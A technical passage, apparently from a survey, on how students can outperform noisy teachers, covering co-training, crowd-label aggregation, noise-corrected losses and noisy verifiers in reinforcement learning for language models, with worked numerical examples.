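A balanced example shows more directly why the student gains. Suppose that half of all pages are positive and that the first-view teacher is right on 70% of each class. A second-view student with 5% true error then makes its mistakes independently of the teacher's. Out of 1,000 pages:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
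| Teacher wrong | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The teacher and student disagree on 320 pages, or 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%. A perfect student would disagree with the teacher on 30%, and no function of the second view can disagree less. A student that could also read the first view might learn the teacher's rule exactly, which would bring the disagreement to zero but leave the student wrong on 30% of pages. This student can't copy the teacher, because the link words don't indicate which pages the teacher gets wrong.

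Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weaker model's mistakes should not be treated as noise, because they are deterministic. In their view, this rules out class-conditional and Tsybakov noise, and even instance-dependent noise is arguably the wrong description.

In an example with movie reviews, the teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that assigns a weight to every word can put all its weight on those two. It then fits the teacher's labels perfectly and repeats all the teacher's mistakes.

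The objection is right about this student but too broad as a general rule. With two classes, and whether or not anything is random,

disagreement = student error + teacher error − 2 × P(both wrong)

If the student has error rate s, the teacher has error rate t, and their mistakes are independent, then both are wrong with probability st and they disagree with probability t + (1 − 2t)s. This is the Angluin-Laird identity with the teacher's error rate in place of the flip rate. The teacher in the page example always gives the same words the same label. But pages with the same link words can have different text, so the teacher's mistakes look like random label flips to a student that sees only the links. Fixed errors act as noise for a student whose own possible errors are unrelated to them. Lang and colleagues' theory is compatible with this, since it includes Blum and Mitchell's result as a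 special case.

The formula also shows how far independence can fail before training goes wrong. Here is the disagreement between the same 70% teacher and various hypotheses that all have 5% true error:

| Share of the hypothesis's mistakes that the teacher also makes | Disagreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 30% (independent) | 32% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 25% |

The truth disagrees with the teacher on 30% of inputs. So a flawed hypothesis fits the labels better than the truth only if the teacher shares more than half of its mistakes. Some correlation is harmless, though it narrows the gap and so increases the amount of data the student needs. What matters is that no hypothesis available to the student has errors concentrated where the teacher is wrong. Separate, independent views guarantee this for every hypothesis at once, at least when the teacher is equally reliable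 on both classes. (When it is not, the noise is class-conditional and the student needs the flipping step.)

Hiding the teacher's evidence from the student does not make their errors independent. In the movie example, one could delete "incredible" and "horrible" from the reviews before training so that the student could not copy the rule directly. But a review that uses "incredible" sarcastically is probably sarcastic elsewhere too, so a student that reads the remaining words may mislabel many of the same reviews.

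### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Independence also makes it possible to check accuracy with very few true labels. If two classifiers use views that are independent given the class, their outputs can be related only through the class. Dasgupta and colleagues used this to derive a bound on error that covers any number of classes and allows classifiers that sometimes abstain, as Yarowsky's program did.

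The two-class case is simple when there is plenty of unlabeled data. Take the inputs that the second classifier puts in some class, and let d be the share of them on which the first classifier disagrees. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that at least a fraction 1 − 2d of those inputs really belong to that class. By independence, the first classifier makes mistakes on these at its usual rate for the class. Those mistakes are all disagreements, so (1 − 2d) times the error rate can be at most d:

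error of the first classifier on the class ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

A disagreement of 5% therefore guarantees an error of at most 5.6%. For smaller samples, the full theorem adds an allowance that grows with the complexity of the classifiers and shrinks with more unlabeled data. The bound applies only if disagreement is low enough on every class. This condition also excludes two classifiers that agree because both always answer "no".

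Two classifiers that both have the classes reversed agree with each other as often as two correct ones. Telling these cases apart is therefore impossible with unlabeled data alone, but a few labeled examples are enough.

The certificate is much less useful when a good student has a poor teacher. In the balanced example, the disagreement d is 32% and the bound is 89%, although the student's true error is only 5%. The bound becomes useful only after the classifiers have improved each other. If a new first-view classifier trained on the student's labels also has 5% error, and the two classifiers' mistakes are still independent, disagreement falls to 9.5% and the bound to 11.7%.

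Without independence, agreement proves very little. Two copies of one model agree on everything, however often they are wrong.

### How often real views are independent

Dasgupta and colleagues concede that the assumption is at best approximately true in practice. It is doubtful even for web pages. The text of a physics course page and the text of the links to it are both likely to mention physics, so even among course pages, one helps to predict the other.

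Du, Ling and Zhou measured how badly real datasets violate co-training's two assumptions in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* For sufficiency, they measured how far classifiers fall short of perfect accuracy on each view and on both together. For independence, they measured how much better than a default guess one view predicts the other's features within a class. On the course-page data, the shortfalls were 12 and 15 percentage points, which they consider small enough to explain why co-training works there.

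Most datasets have no natural views. Du and colleagues took 30 standard datasets and split the features of each at random in 20 different ways. Co-training always helped when the sufficiency shortfall was below 8 points and the dependence below 22, but every split in that range came from two of the datasets. With random splits, co-training significantly beat training on the labeled examples alone on 5 datasets, made no significant difference on 17 and did worse on 8. The results improved to 13 wins, 16 ties and 1 loss when they searched for better splits using all the true labels, but anyone who had those labels wouldn't need co-training. With only the small labeled sets available, they could neither verify the assumptions nor split the features reliably, and the results were 8 wins, 17 ties and 5 losses.

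Experiments on text also gave mixed results. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000) found that methods that use a natural, independent split do better than methods that ignore it, and that an artificial split sometimes helps too. But *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views* (Ng and Cardie, 2003) found that ordinary self-training outperformed co-training on a language task with no natural split.

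Independence between the views is sufficient for co-training but not necessary. *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007) concludes that the back-and-forth version can succeed even when the views are more than weakly dependent. Other theories replace independence with expansion, the milder condition that sets of wrongly labeled inputs have many correctly labeled neighbors.

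## Combining many fallible labellers, 1979 to 2025

Co-training makes a teacher's mistakes look random by giving the student a different view of each input. A crowd can get a similar effect from different people. Suppose that several labelers answer the same yes-or-no question, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of three is then right with probability

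0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With 11 labelers, the figure is about 92%. If all 11 copy one source, it stays at 70%.

A student can therefore be more accurate than each of its labellers without correcting any of the majority's errors. If it exactly reproduces the majority vote of 11 people, it is only as accurate as that vote, but it is 22 percentage points more accurate than any one person.

Voting is not always the best use of a labeling budget. A student trained on randomly flipped labels already averages over many inputs, and the number of examples it needs grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. Taking the majority of three labels lowers η from 30% to 21.6%. By that bound, the student then needs half as many examples but three labels for each, or about 50% more labels in total. If new examples cost nothing, it is better to label each one once. However, repeated labels also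 show which labelers are reliable.

### Grading labelers without an answer key

Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, so it would be better to ignore the two weaker labellers, but this requires knowing which ones they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patients' true condition.

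Their model gives each clinician a table of confusion rates: how often that clinician gives each answer for each true class. This is class-conditional noise with a separate table for every labeler. The model also assumes that the labelers answer independently, given the true class. The estimation loop runs as follows:

1. Guess the truth. For each patient, the share of clinicians who gave an answer serves as the probability that it is correct.
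2. Treat these probabilities as if they were true, and use them to estimate how common each class is and to fill in each clinician's table.
3. Recompute the probabilities for each patient. For each class, multiply its overall share by the table entries for the answers that the clinicians gave, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

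The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose fit and unfit patients are equally common, and the two 60% labellers say "fit" while the 90% labeller says "unfit". The products are 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 for "fit" and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 for "unfit", so the patient is unfit with 80% probability.

It may seem odd that accuracies can be found without any true answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use a shortcut that makes the reason clear. Write each labeler's accuracy p as a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For two independent labelers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their two values of a. Three labelers form three pairs, which give three equations in three unknowns. In the example, the good labeler agrees with each weak one 58% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 52% of the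 time. The products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so

a² for the good labeler = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

This gives a = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, as it should.

If the two weak labelers copy each other, they agree every time, and the same formula wrongly rates them at 100% and the good labeler at 58%. Fu and colleagues' full method lets users declare such dependencies. As in co-training, agreement can't rule out that all the labelers have the answers reversed, so every method of this kind has to assume that they are better than chance on the whole.

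### How many answers are enough

Dawid and Skene called their algorithm a "slow but sure way" to find the best-fitting error rates. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) objected that such algorithms depended heavily on the starting guess and had no performance guarantee, and they offered an alternative that had one.

They assume that each worker has a fixed accuracy p, the same on every task and for both possible answers. They also assume that errors are independent and that workers are drawn at random from a population whose average accuracy is above one half. They measure the quality of the crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)². If some workers are always right and the rest guess, q is the share who are always right.

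Their algorithm also alternates between tasks and workers, giving more weight to workers whose answers match the weighted votes of others. The average error stays below ε with (32/q) ln(2/ε) answers per task if there are enough tasks, the taskmaster assigns them at random, and each worker does at least 1 + 1/q of them.

For q = 0.3 and a 5% error, this formula requires about 390 answers per task. Their lower bound shows that no method can guarantee the same result for every crowd of that quality with fewer than about 4. The number needed seems to be much closer to 4. In simulations with q = 0.3, the algorithm beat majority voting with only five answers per task. They also had 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, answer 50 questions about which colors look alike. They estimated q at 0.175. The theory predicted that the algorithm would beat majority voting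 from about five answers per task, and it began to do so at about eight.

In the worst case, majority voting needs a number of answers per task proportional to 1/q², compared with 1/q for an algorithm that weights workers by reliability. With n answers to a task, about qn come from workers who know the answer. The guessers' votes mostly cancel but leave a random surplus of about √n on one side, and the informed votes reliably exceed that surplus only when n is well above 1/q². An algorithm that can identify the informed workers needs just one of them per task, which takes about 1/q answers. If q falls tenfold, the number of answers needed therefore rises tenfold with weighting and a hundredfold with majority voting.

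None of this helps if the same questions mislead most workers, because the model has no hard tasks.

### Rules that vote

Labelers can also be programs. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method in which a user writes short programs, called labeling functions, that each vote on a label or abstain. To find sentences that say a gene causes a disease, one function might consult a database and another might look for the word "causes". The system then applies the Dawid-Skene idea to these rules, estimating how often each function is right by finding the accuracies that best explain the pattern of votes.

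The student trains on the resulting probabilities. If the votes make "causal" 80% likely for some sentence, the student's loss on that sentence is 0.8 times the loss for "causal" plus 0.2 times the loss for "not causal".

Ratner and colleagues compared data programming with an older system that took the label from the first rule that applied. With the same rules, data programming improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by an average of 2.34 points across three tasks. The largest improvements, 3.6 and 4.9 points, came on a task with only seven rules, where more than one rule voted on just 0.35% of candidates. With so little overlap, the benefit probably came from giving less weight to labels from the weaker rules. Models trained with a later system, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labeled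 sets.

The 2016 paper also proves that, with a fixed set of rules and ever more unlabeled data, the student approaches the best model in its class at the same rate as it would with true labels. One condition is that the true label is independent of the input's features, given the rules' votes. Lang and colleagues point out that if this were true, training a student would be pointless, because the votes would already contain everything the input reveals about the label.

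Ratner and colleagues assume that once the teacher's labels are known, the student's features add no information about the truth. This is nearly the reverse of Blum and Mitchell's condition, under which the teacher's label and the student's features are independent given the truth. Under Ratner and colleagues' assumption, the student can learn to imitate the best combination of votes but cannot improve on it.

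Fu and colleagues proved a bound on the student's error that drops this condition, but it doesn't predict a gain either. Lang and colleagues calculated the bound for two balanced classes and rules that are wrong on a share α of the inputs they cover. On the covered inputs, it is 4α(1 − α). If the rules are wrong 20% of the time, the bound is 64%, which is worse than guessing. Even at α = 5%, it is 19%. The bound also counts every input that no rule covers as a mistake. Lang and colleagues offer a different bound based on expansion.

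In practice, students did better than either theorem suggests. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the trained model clearly beat the combined labels on four of seven tasks, by between 3 and 11 F1 points. For one task, finding commercials in television news, the rules used simple cues such as the black frames before and after a commercial, while the student, a deep network, could pick up subtler visual features. On another task, finding interviews with Bernie Sanders, the combined labels scored 93.0 and the student 91.9. Those rules relied on a face classifier that had already learned to recognize Sanders from thousands of examples, and the student had too little data to match it.

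How much the weighting matters is less clear. Lang and colleagues cite results in which most methods of combining rules do not beat a plain majority vote by much once a student has trained on the labels. Fu and colleagues' weighting improved the student by at most 4 points over majority voting on the four tasks where positive examples were common, but by 30 to 34 points on the three where positives made up 12% of the data or less.

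### One network, thirty-one doctors

Both approaches reduce the labelers' opinions to one label or probability before training the student. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) kept the opinions separate. Doctors had graded 126,522 photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. For the test images, three retina specialists discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

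A network trained on the average of the doctors' opinions had a test error of 23.83%. Guan and colleagues then gave the network 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others together. Each output learned to predict the grades of its doctor or group, and the network averaged the 31 predictions at test time.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
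| Average opinion | 23.83% |
| Labels re-estimated with a Dawid-Skene-style algorithm | 23.74% |
| Separate output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Separate output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

Estimating the doctors' reliability and correcting the labels hardly helped. Guan and colleagues attribute the success of separate outputs to the network extracting more information from each image when it has to predict who gave which grade. The learned weights also favor a doctor's output if its mistakes differ from those of the others. These results compare networks with each other, so they don't measure the student's gain over the doctors.

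The same paper measures the gain over the teacher directly on handwritten digits, where the true labels are known. A small network had 1.01% test error when it trained on correct labels. When the researchers replaced half of the labels with random wrong digits, the error rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the network's error was 8.23%, almost 72 percentage points lower than that of the labels it trained on.

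This is possible because there are ten classes. At 80% noise, an image of a 7 has a 20% chance of being labelled "7" and about a 9% chance of getting each wrong label. Among many similar images, the correct label is therefore the most common, although it is far from a majority. Each image kept the same label throughout training, so the errors must have averaged out across images. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 such labels contain only as much information as 1,148 correct ones, and found that training on about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar test error. They note that all this assumes the teacher's errors are random.

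### A chess model that outplays its players

A language model trained on text by many people also learns from a crowd, although nobody collects votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transcendence* by training networks to predict the next character in written records of online chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

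With enough data, such a model learns the average of its players' habits. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide equally among six blunders. A model that samples moves in these proportions plays like a randomly chosen player, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its average result cannot exceed that of the best player in the data. Lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, shifts probability towards the likeliest move. Near zero, the model plays the best move every time, although most players would have missed it. (The network writes moves one character at a time, so this is only approximately a vote on whole moves.)

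Averaging also works for specialists. If five experts choose among ten possible moves, and each is perfect in a different kind of position and guesses in all others, the best move in any position gets an average probability of 28% and every other move gets 8%. The move with the highest average is therefore always right, though each expert alone would be guessing in four positions out of five.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. For the 1000 model, low temperature raised the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The benefit came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

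Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. Stronger players choose more similar moves, so their mistakes cancel less. They confirmed that moves varied less in the datasets with higher caps, but only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames. Three models are also a small sample. The two weaker datasets led to about the same rating, so it's also possible that a small network playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it trains on.

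A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), separates this denoising from two other ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from. Low temperature is enough for denoising if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Selecting the right specialist can work if experts mostly produce data within their own field. A model may also combine knowledge from several experts to answer questions none of them could, if the training data contains enough varied examples of such combinations. The framework does not cover discovering skills that no expert had, and Zhang and colleagues likewise say their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

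## Training losses that tolerate or correct noise, 2008 to 2026

Random label flips preserve the ranking of hypotheses if the learner ranks them by counting the predictions that differ from the labels. In practice, learners usually minimize a smooth substitute for that count, called a surrogate loss, and the flips can then change the ranking.

Suppose a classifier gives each input a score, whose sign is the prediction and whose size is the confidence. The margin m is the score if the label is positive and minus the score if the label is negative, so a positive margin means that prediction and label agree. A surrogate φ(m) is large for confident mistakes and small for confident correct answers. A flipped label turns m into −m, so at flip rate η the average loss is

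(1 − η)φ(m) + ηφ(−m) = (1 − 2η)φ(m) + η[φ(m) + φ(−m)]

The first term on the right is the clean loss, shrunk by the same factor as in the Angluin-Laird identity. When φ counts mistakes, the bracket equals 1, so noise does not change the ranking of hypotheses. For most surrogates, the bracket grows with confidence. With the loss e^(−m), it is 3.1 at a margin of 1 and 148 at a margin of 5. Noise therefore adds a penalty for confidence, which can give a worse hypothesis a lower loss than a better one.

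### Four examples that defeat boosting

Boosting combines many weak rules into one weighted vote. The best-known version, AdaBoost, chooses the weights to minimize the sum of e^(−m) over the training examples, where m is the label (±1) times the weighted vote. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) proved that penalizing confident disagreement with noisy labels can cause AdaBoost to fail, along with every other booster that minimizes a convex loss of this general shape. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they construct a small dataset that a simple classifier gets entirely right but the booster, trained on the flipped labels, gets half wrong.

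The dataset has two features and four examples, whose true labels are all positive. One example is at (1, 0), one (the "puller") is at (γ, 5γ), and two (the "penalizers") are at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The first feature is positive in all four, so a classifier that uses only that feature makes no mistakes. With correct labels, AdaBoost quickly finds a perfect classifier.

With γ = 0.01 and 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost's average loss on any one example is lowest at a margin of about 1.1. A weight of 1.1 on the first feature gives the example at (1, 0) that margin but leaves the other three with margins of only 0.011. A weight of 110 would raise those three to 1.1, but the loss on each flipped copy of the example at (1, 0) would then be e^110. Using the second feature, where the puller outweighs the two penalizers, gives a much lower loss. The loss is lowest at weights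 of about 1.1 and 10.4, which give the puller a margin of 0.53 and the penalizers a margin of −0.09, so the classifier misclassifies the penalizers. The average loss at these weights is 0.864, compared with at least 0.887 for any weights that classify all four examples correctly.

So a teacher that is wrong 10% of the time produces a student that is wrong 50% of the time, even though the errors are random and the student's class contains a perfect rule. More data would not help, because these figures are already averages over the noise. Long and Servedio also prove that neither stopping training early nor limiting the total weight helps. Boosters that arrange their rules in a branching program, instead of taking a weighted vote, can learn the same data perfectly.

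Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the restriction to linear separators, not to the loss or the algorithm. Long and Servedio's own analysis supports this view. They note that a learner free to choose any scoring function could give all errors the same low loss by having the same low confidence on every input. In the example, such a learner would give all four inputs a margin of 1.1 and classify them all correctly.

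### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, kept the surrogate but changed what it charges for each label. Suppose an annotator mislabels dogs at rate ρ_dog and cats at rate ρ_cat, and let L(dog) and L(cat) be the losses that a prediction would incur under each label. The corrected loss L* has to equal the clean loss on average, whichever animal the photograph shows:

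(1 − ρ_dog) L*(dog) + ρ_dog L*(cat) = L(dog)

(1 − ρ_cat) L*(cat) + ρ_cat L*(dog) = L(cat)

Solving the two equations gives

L*(dog) = [(1 − ρ_cat) L(dog) − ρ_dog L(cat)] / (1 − ρ_dog − ρ_cat)

L*(cat) = [(1 − ρ_dog) L(cat) − ρ_cat L(dog)] / (1 − ρ_dog − ρ_cat)

The annotator in the earlier example mislabels 60% of dogs and 10% of cats. Suppose a student model gives a photograph an 80% probability of showing a dog. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the label.

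| Label | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.22 | −2.55 |
| "cat" | 1.61 | 2.07 |

If the animal is a dog, the average corrected loss is 0.4 × (−2.55) + 0.6 × 2.07 = 0.22. If it is a cat, the average is 0.1 × (−2.55) + 0.9 × 2.07 = 1.61. Both averages equal the ordinary loss on the true label.

With enough data, a student that minimizes the corrected loss therefore does as well as one that minimizes the ordinary loss on true labels. This also removes the failure in Long and Servedio's dataset. But the correction increases variance. The corrected losses in the table are 4.6 apart, while the ordinary ones are 1.4 apart. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound, the part of the error due to limited data grows by a factor of up to 2/(1 − ρ_dog − ρ_cat), which is almost 7 here. The corrected loss may also not be convex, which makes it harder to minimize. It stays convex for the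 logistic and squared losses, but not for the hinge loss that support vector machines use.

Natarajan and colleagues' other method only reweights the labels. The annotator in the example calls 40% of dogs and 10% of cats "dog", so "cat" is the more common label even on photographs of dogs. A student trained without correcting for the noise will call everything a cat. Choosing "dog" whenever the probability of a "dog" label exceeds 25% would recover the true classes, and weighting every "dog" label three times as heavily as a "cat" label has the same effect. When the two flip rates are equal, the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary training.

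They tested this case on a standard two-dimensional dataset whose classes no straight line can separate. An ordinary support vector machine scored 90.8% with clean labels, 90.6% with 20% of labels flipped and 88.5% with 40% flipped. A flexible enough student may therefore need no correction. The corrected logistic loss did less well where data was scarce. On a heart-disease dataset of 270 patients, its accuracy fell from 83% at 20% noise to 57% at 40%, close to the 56% that always guessing the larger class would score.

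### Correcting the prediction instead

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to many classes and to neural networks. Its noise matrix T lists the probability that each true class receives each label. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, and with two classes it gives Natarajan and colleagues' formula. Forward correction keeps the loss unchanged and multiplies the student's predicted probabilities by T, which turns a prediction of the true class into a prediction of the label.

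The matrix T gives the probability of each label for each true class. Here, photographs of dogs carry the label "dog" 40% of the time, and photographs of other animals carry it 10% of the time. If the student assigns a photograph an 80% probability of showing a dog, theaggregate probability of the label "dog" is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%. Training compares this 34% with the labels. For clear photographs of dogs, the student can match the 40% rate only by assigning a 100% probability to dog. At test time, the student outputs its own prediction without applying T.

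Forward correction did better than backward correction in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. It avoids inverting T, a step that produces very large weights when the labels barely distinguish two classes. However, forward correction guarantees only that the best hypothesis stays the same, and only if the student can represent the true probabilities, while backward correction preserves the average loss of every hypothesis and therefore their ranking.

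A flexible student can also memorize individual labels, and forward correction does not prevent this. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a limit on how far training may reduce the loss, because label noise determines the lowest average loss a student can reach without memorizing. In the example, 40% of the labels on clear photographs of dogs are "dog" and 60% are "cat", so no prediction based on the photograph can achieve an average loss below 0.67. A lower training loss means that the student has started to memorize.

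### Losses that need no flip rates

Some losses keep the right ranking without any correction. With two classes, this happens if φ(m) + φ(−m) is constant, because the penalty for confidence then disappears. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave conditions for more than two classes. The central one is symmetry: for any prediction, the losses under all K possible labels must add up to the same constant C. If noise replaces the true label y with each wrong label equally often, at a total rate η, the average loss is

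(1 − η)L(y) + η(C − L(y))/(K − 1) = [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] L(y) + constant

The factor in square brackets is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Training doesn't require knowing the value of η.

Mean absolute error is symmetric, unlike cross-entropy. Up to a constant factor, it equals 1 − p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the label. The values of 1 − p for the K possible labels always sum to K − 1.

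The disadvantage of mean absolute error is slow learning. When the network gives a label only 1% probability, mean absolute error pushes it towards that label a hundredth as strongly as cross-entropy does. This protects the network from wrong labels, but correct labels on hard examples have just as little influence. *L_DMI* (2019) cites evidence that mean absolute error performs poorly with deep networks. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) offers a compromise, the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives the label. At q = 1 this is mean absolute error, and as q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. At q = ½, the push towards a label with 1% probability is a tenth as strong as with cross-entropy. Such a loss is easy to use, but it gives up some of mean absolute error's exact tolerance of label noise.

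### Estimating flip rates from noisy labels

These corrections need the flip rates, which can sometimes be estimated from noisy labels alone. Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, require that labels be mostly right on average, meaning that the two flip rates sum to less than one. They also require the classes to be mutually irreducible, meaning that neither class's input distribution is a mixture that includes the other's.

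Patrini and colleagues make a slightly stronger assumption that is easier to picture, which is that each class has "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to it. We can then read T from the predictions of a network trained on the noisy labels. If the network's predicted probability of the label "dog" is 10% for the clearest cats and 40% for the clearest dogs, the annotator mislabels 10% of cats and 60% of dogs.

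Without that assumption, the same labels can have two explanations. Suppose the probability that a photograph is labelled "dog" ranges from 10% to 90%. The photographs may all be clear and the annotator may be wrong 10% of the time, or the annotator may make no mistakes and even the clearest photographs may be ambiguous. Angluin and Laird's procedure for bounding the flip rate had a similar weakness.

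The method also needs the network's probabilities to be accurate, and Patrini and colleagues found that estimating the noise was the main limit on performance in their experiments. Moderate errors in the estimates may do little harm, though. When Natarajan and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithms wrong flip rates, accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the correct rates.

### When the flip rate depends on the input

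None of these corrections handles a flip rate that varies freely from one photograph to the next. Let p(x) be the probability that input x is truly positive and ρ(x) its flip rate, the same for both classes. The probability of a positive label is then

½ + (1 − 2ρ(x))(p(x) − ½)

The more common label is still the right answer where ρ(x) is below one half, as under Massart noise. If ρ(x) is above one half, the best prediction of the observed label is the wrong answer, and more data only increases the student's confidence in it.

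This gives an exact gain for a student with unlimited data and no restriction on its hypotheses, provided that the truth is a fixed function of the input. The student is wrong exactly where the flip rate exceeds one half, so

gain = average flip rate − share of inputs with a flip rate above one half

Suppose a teacher mislabels a difficult tenth of the photographs 70% of the time and the rest 20% of the time. The teacher's error is 25% and the student's is 10%, a gain of 15 points. A fixed model's flip rate on any photograph is always 0 or 1, so the two errors are equal and the gain is zero, as the copying argument predicts.

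Label noise can do more harm to students restricted to a simple form, such as a linear boundary, than to flexible ones. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2020) found that nearest-neighbor methods and flexible support vector machines can still converge on the best classifier as fast as with clean labels. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a boundary between the averages of the classes, usually goes wrong unless the classes are equally common. If one class makes up 20% of the data and noise flips 20% of all labels, half of the examples labeled as that class belong to the other, so its estimated average is far off. These results assume that the noise does not change which label is most likely for any input.

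Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, dropped that assumption. They measure relative signal strength, which compares how clearly the noisy labels and the clean labels favor the right answer at each input. With equal flip rates for both classes it is simply 1 − 2ρ(x), or zero where the noise reverses the answer. Suppose that it exceeds some κ on all but a share ε of inputs. A student that minimizes disagreements and ignores the noise then has an error above the best possible of at most about

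ε + (1/κ)√(V/n)

where n is the number of labels and V measures the flexibility of the student's class. They also prove that, with two classes, no method that sees only noisy labels can guarantee an excess below about ε/2 + (1/κ)√(1/n) on every such problem. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. A learner that knows more about the noise can still do much better, as the annotator who mislabels 60% of dogs shows.

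The theorem is about counting disagreements, and it assumes that the student's class contains the best predictor of the noisy labels. To approach these conditions in practice, Zhu and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression to fit a linear classifier to the outputs of DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels. They left the network itself unchanged. The labels came from people who had sorted small photographs into 10 or 100 categories.

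| Human labels | Best earlier method compared | Linear classifier, noise ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, one set of annotators | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 10 categories, noisiest set | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 categories | 73.8% | 83.2% |

In the noisiest set, 40.2% of the labels were wrong, but the student's error was only 4.3%, a gain of about 36 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the noise changed which label was most likely for at most 4% of images, which is close to the student's error. Much of the gain must come from DINOv2, which had learned from a vast number of other images. Zhu and colleagues find that the accuracy of this approach depends on the quality of the features. The features also help against noise, because a linear classifier on top of them has little capacity to memorize individual wrong labels.

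### Verifiers with known error rates

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same corrections to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models in mathematics and programming. The teacher in this method is a verifier, such as a program that compares results with an answer key, and it grades the model's answers instead of supplying answers to copy. The model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

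A verifier can reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). If these errors are random, a correct answer's average reward exceeds a wrong answer's by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J, which is one minus the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, is the divisor in Natarajan and colleagues' formula. GRPO, the usual training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so J scales the signal. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero, and a collapse when it is negative. They tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 programming problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the results at J = 0.3. The model solved 16.0% of problems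 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a perfect verifier.

Longer training may not close such gaps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the loss of accuracy persisted in two small models even with substantially more computation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) give one possible reason in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Training often includes a fixed penalty for drifting from the original model. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the model settles at a lower accuracy.

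El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − false-positive rate)/J. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group's average reward, this amounts to dividing the signal by J, which restores the original balance between reward and penalty. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the correction, so they estimate what the spread would be without noise and divide by that instead.

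They first added artificial errors to a perfect verifier of school mathematics problems. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, the correction raised a small model's accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% without noise. They then used real reward models as verifiers and estimated their error rates on a fifth of the training problems, for which they had true answers. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting for this raised another small model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in these tests. In programming, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

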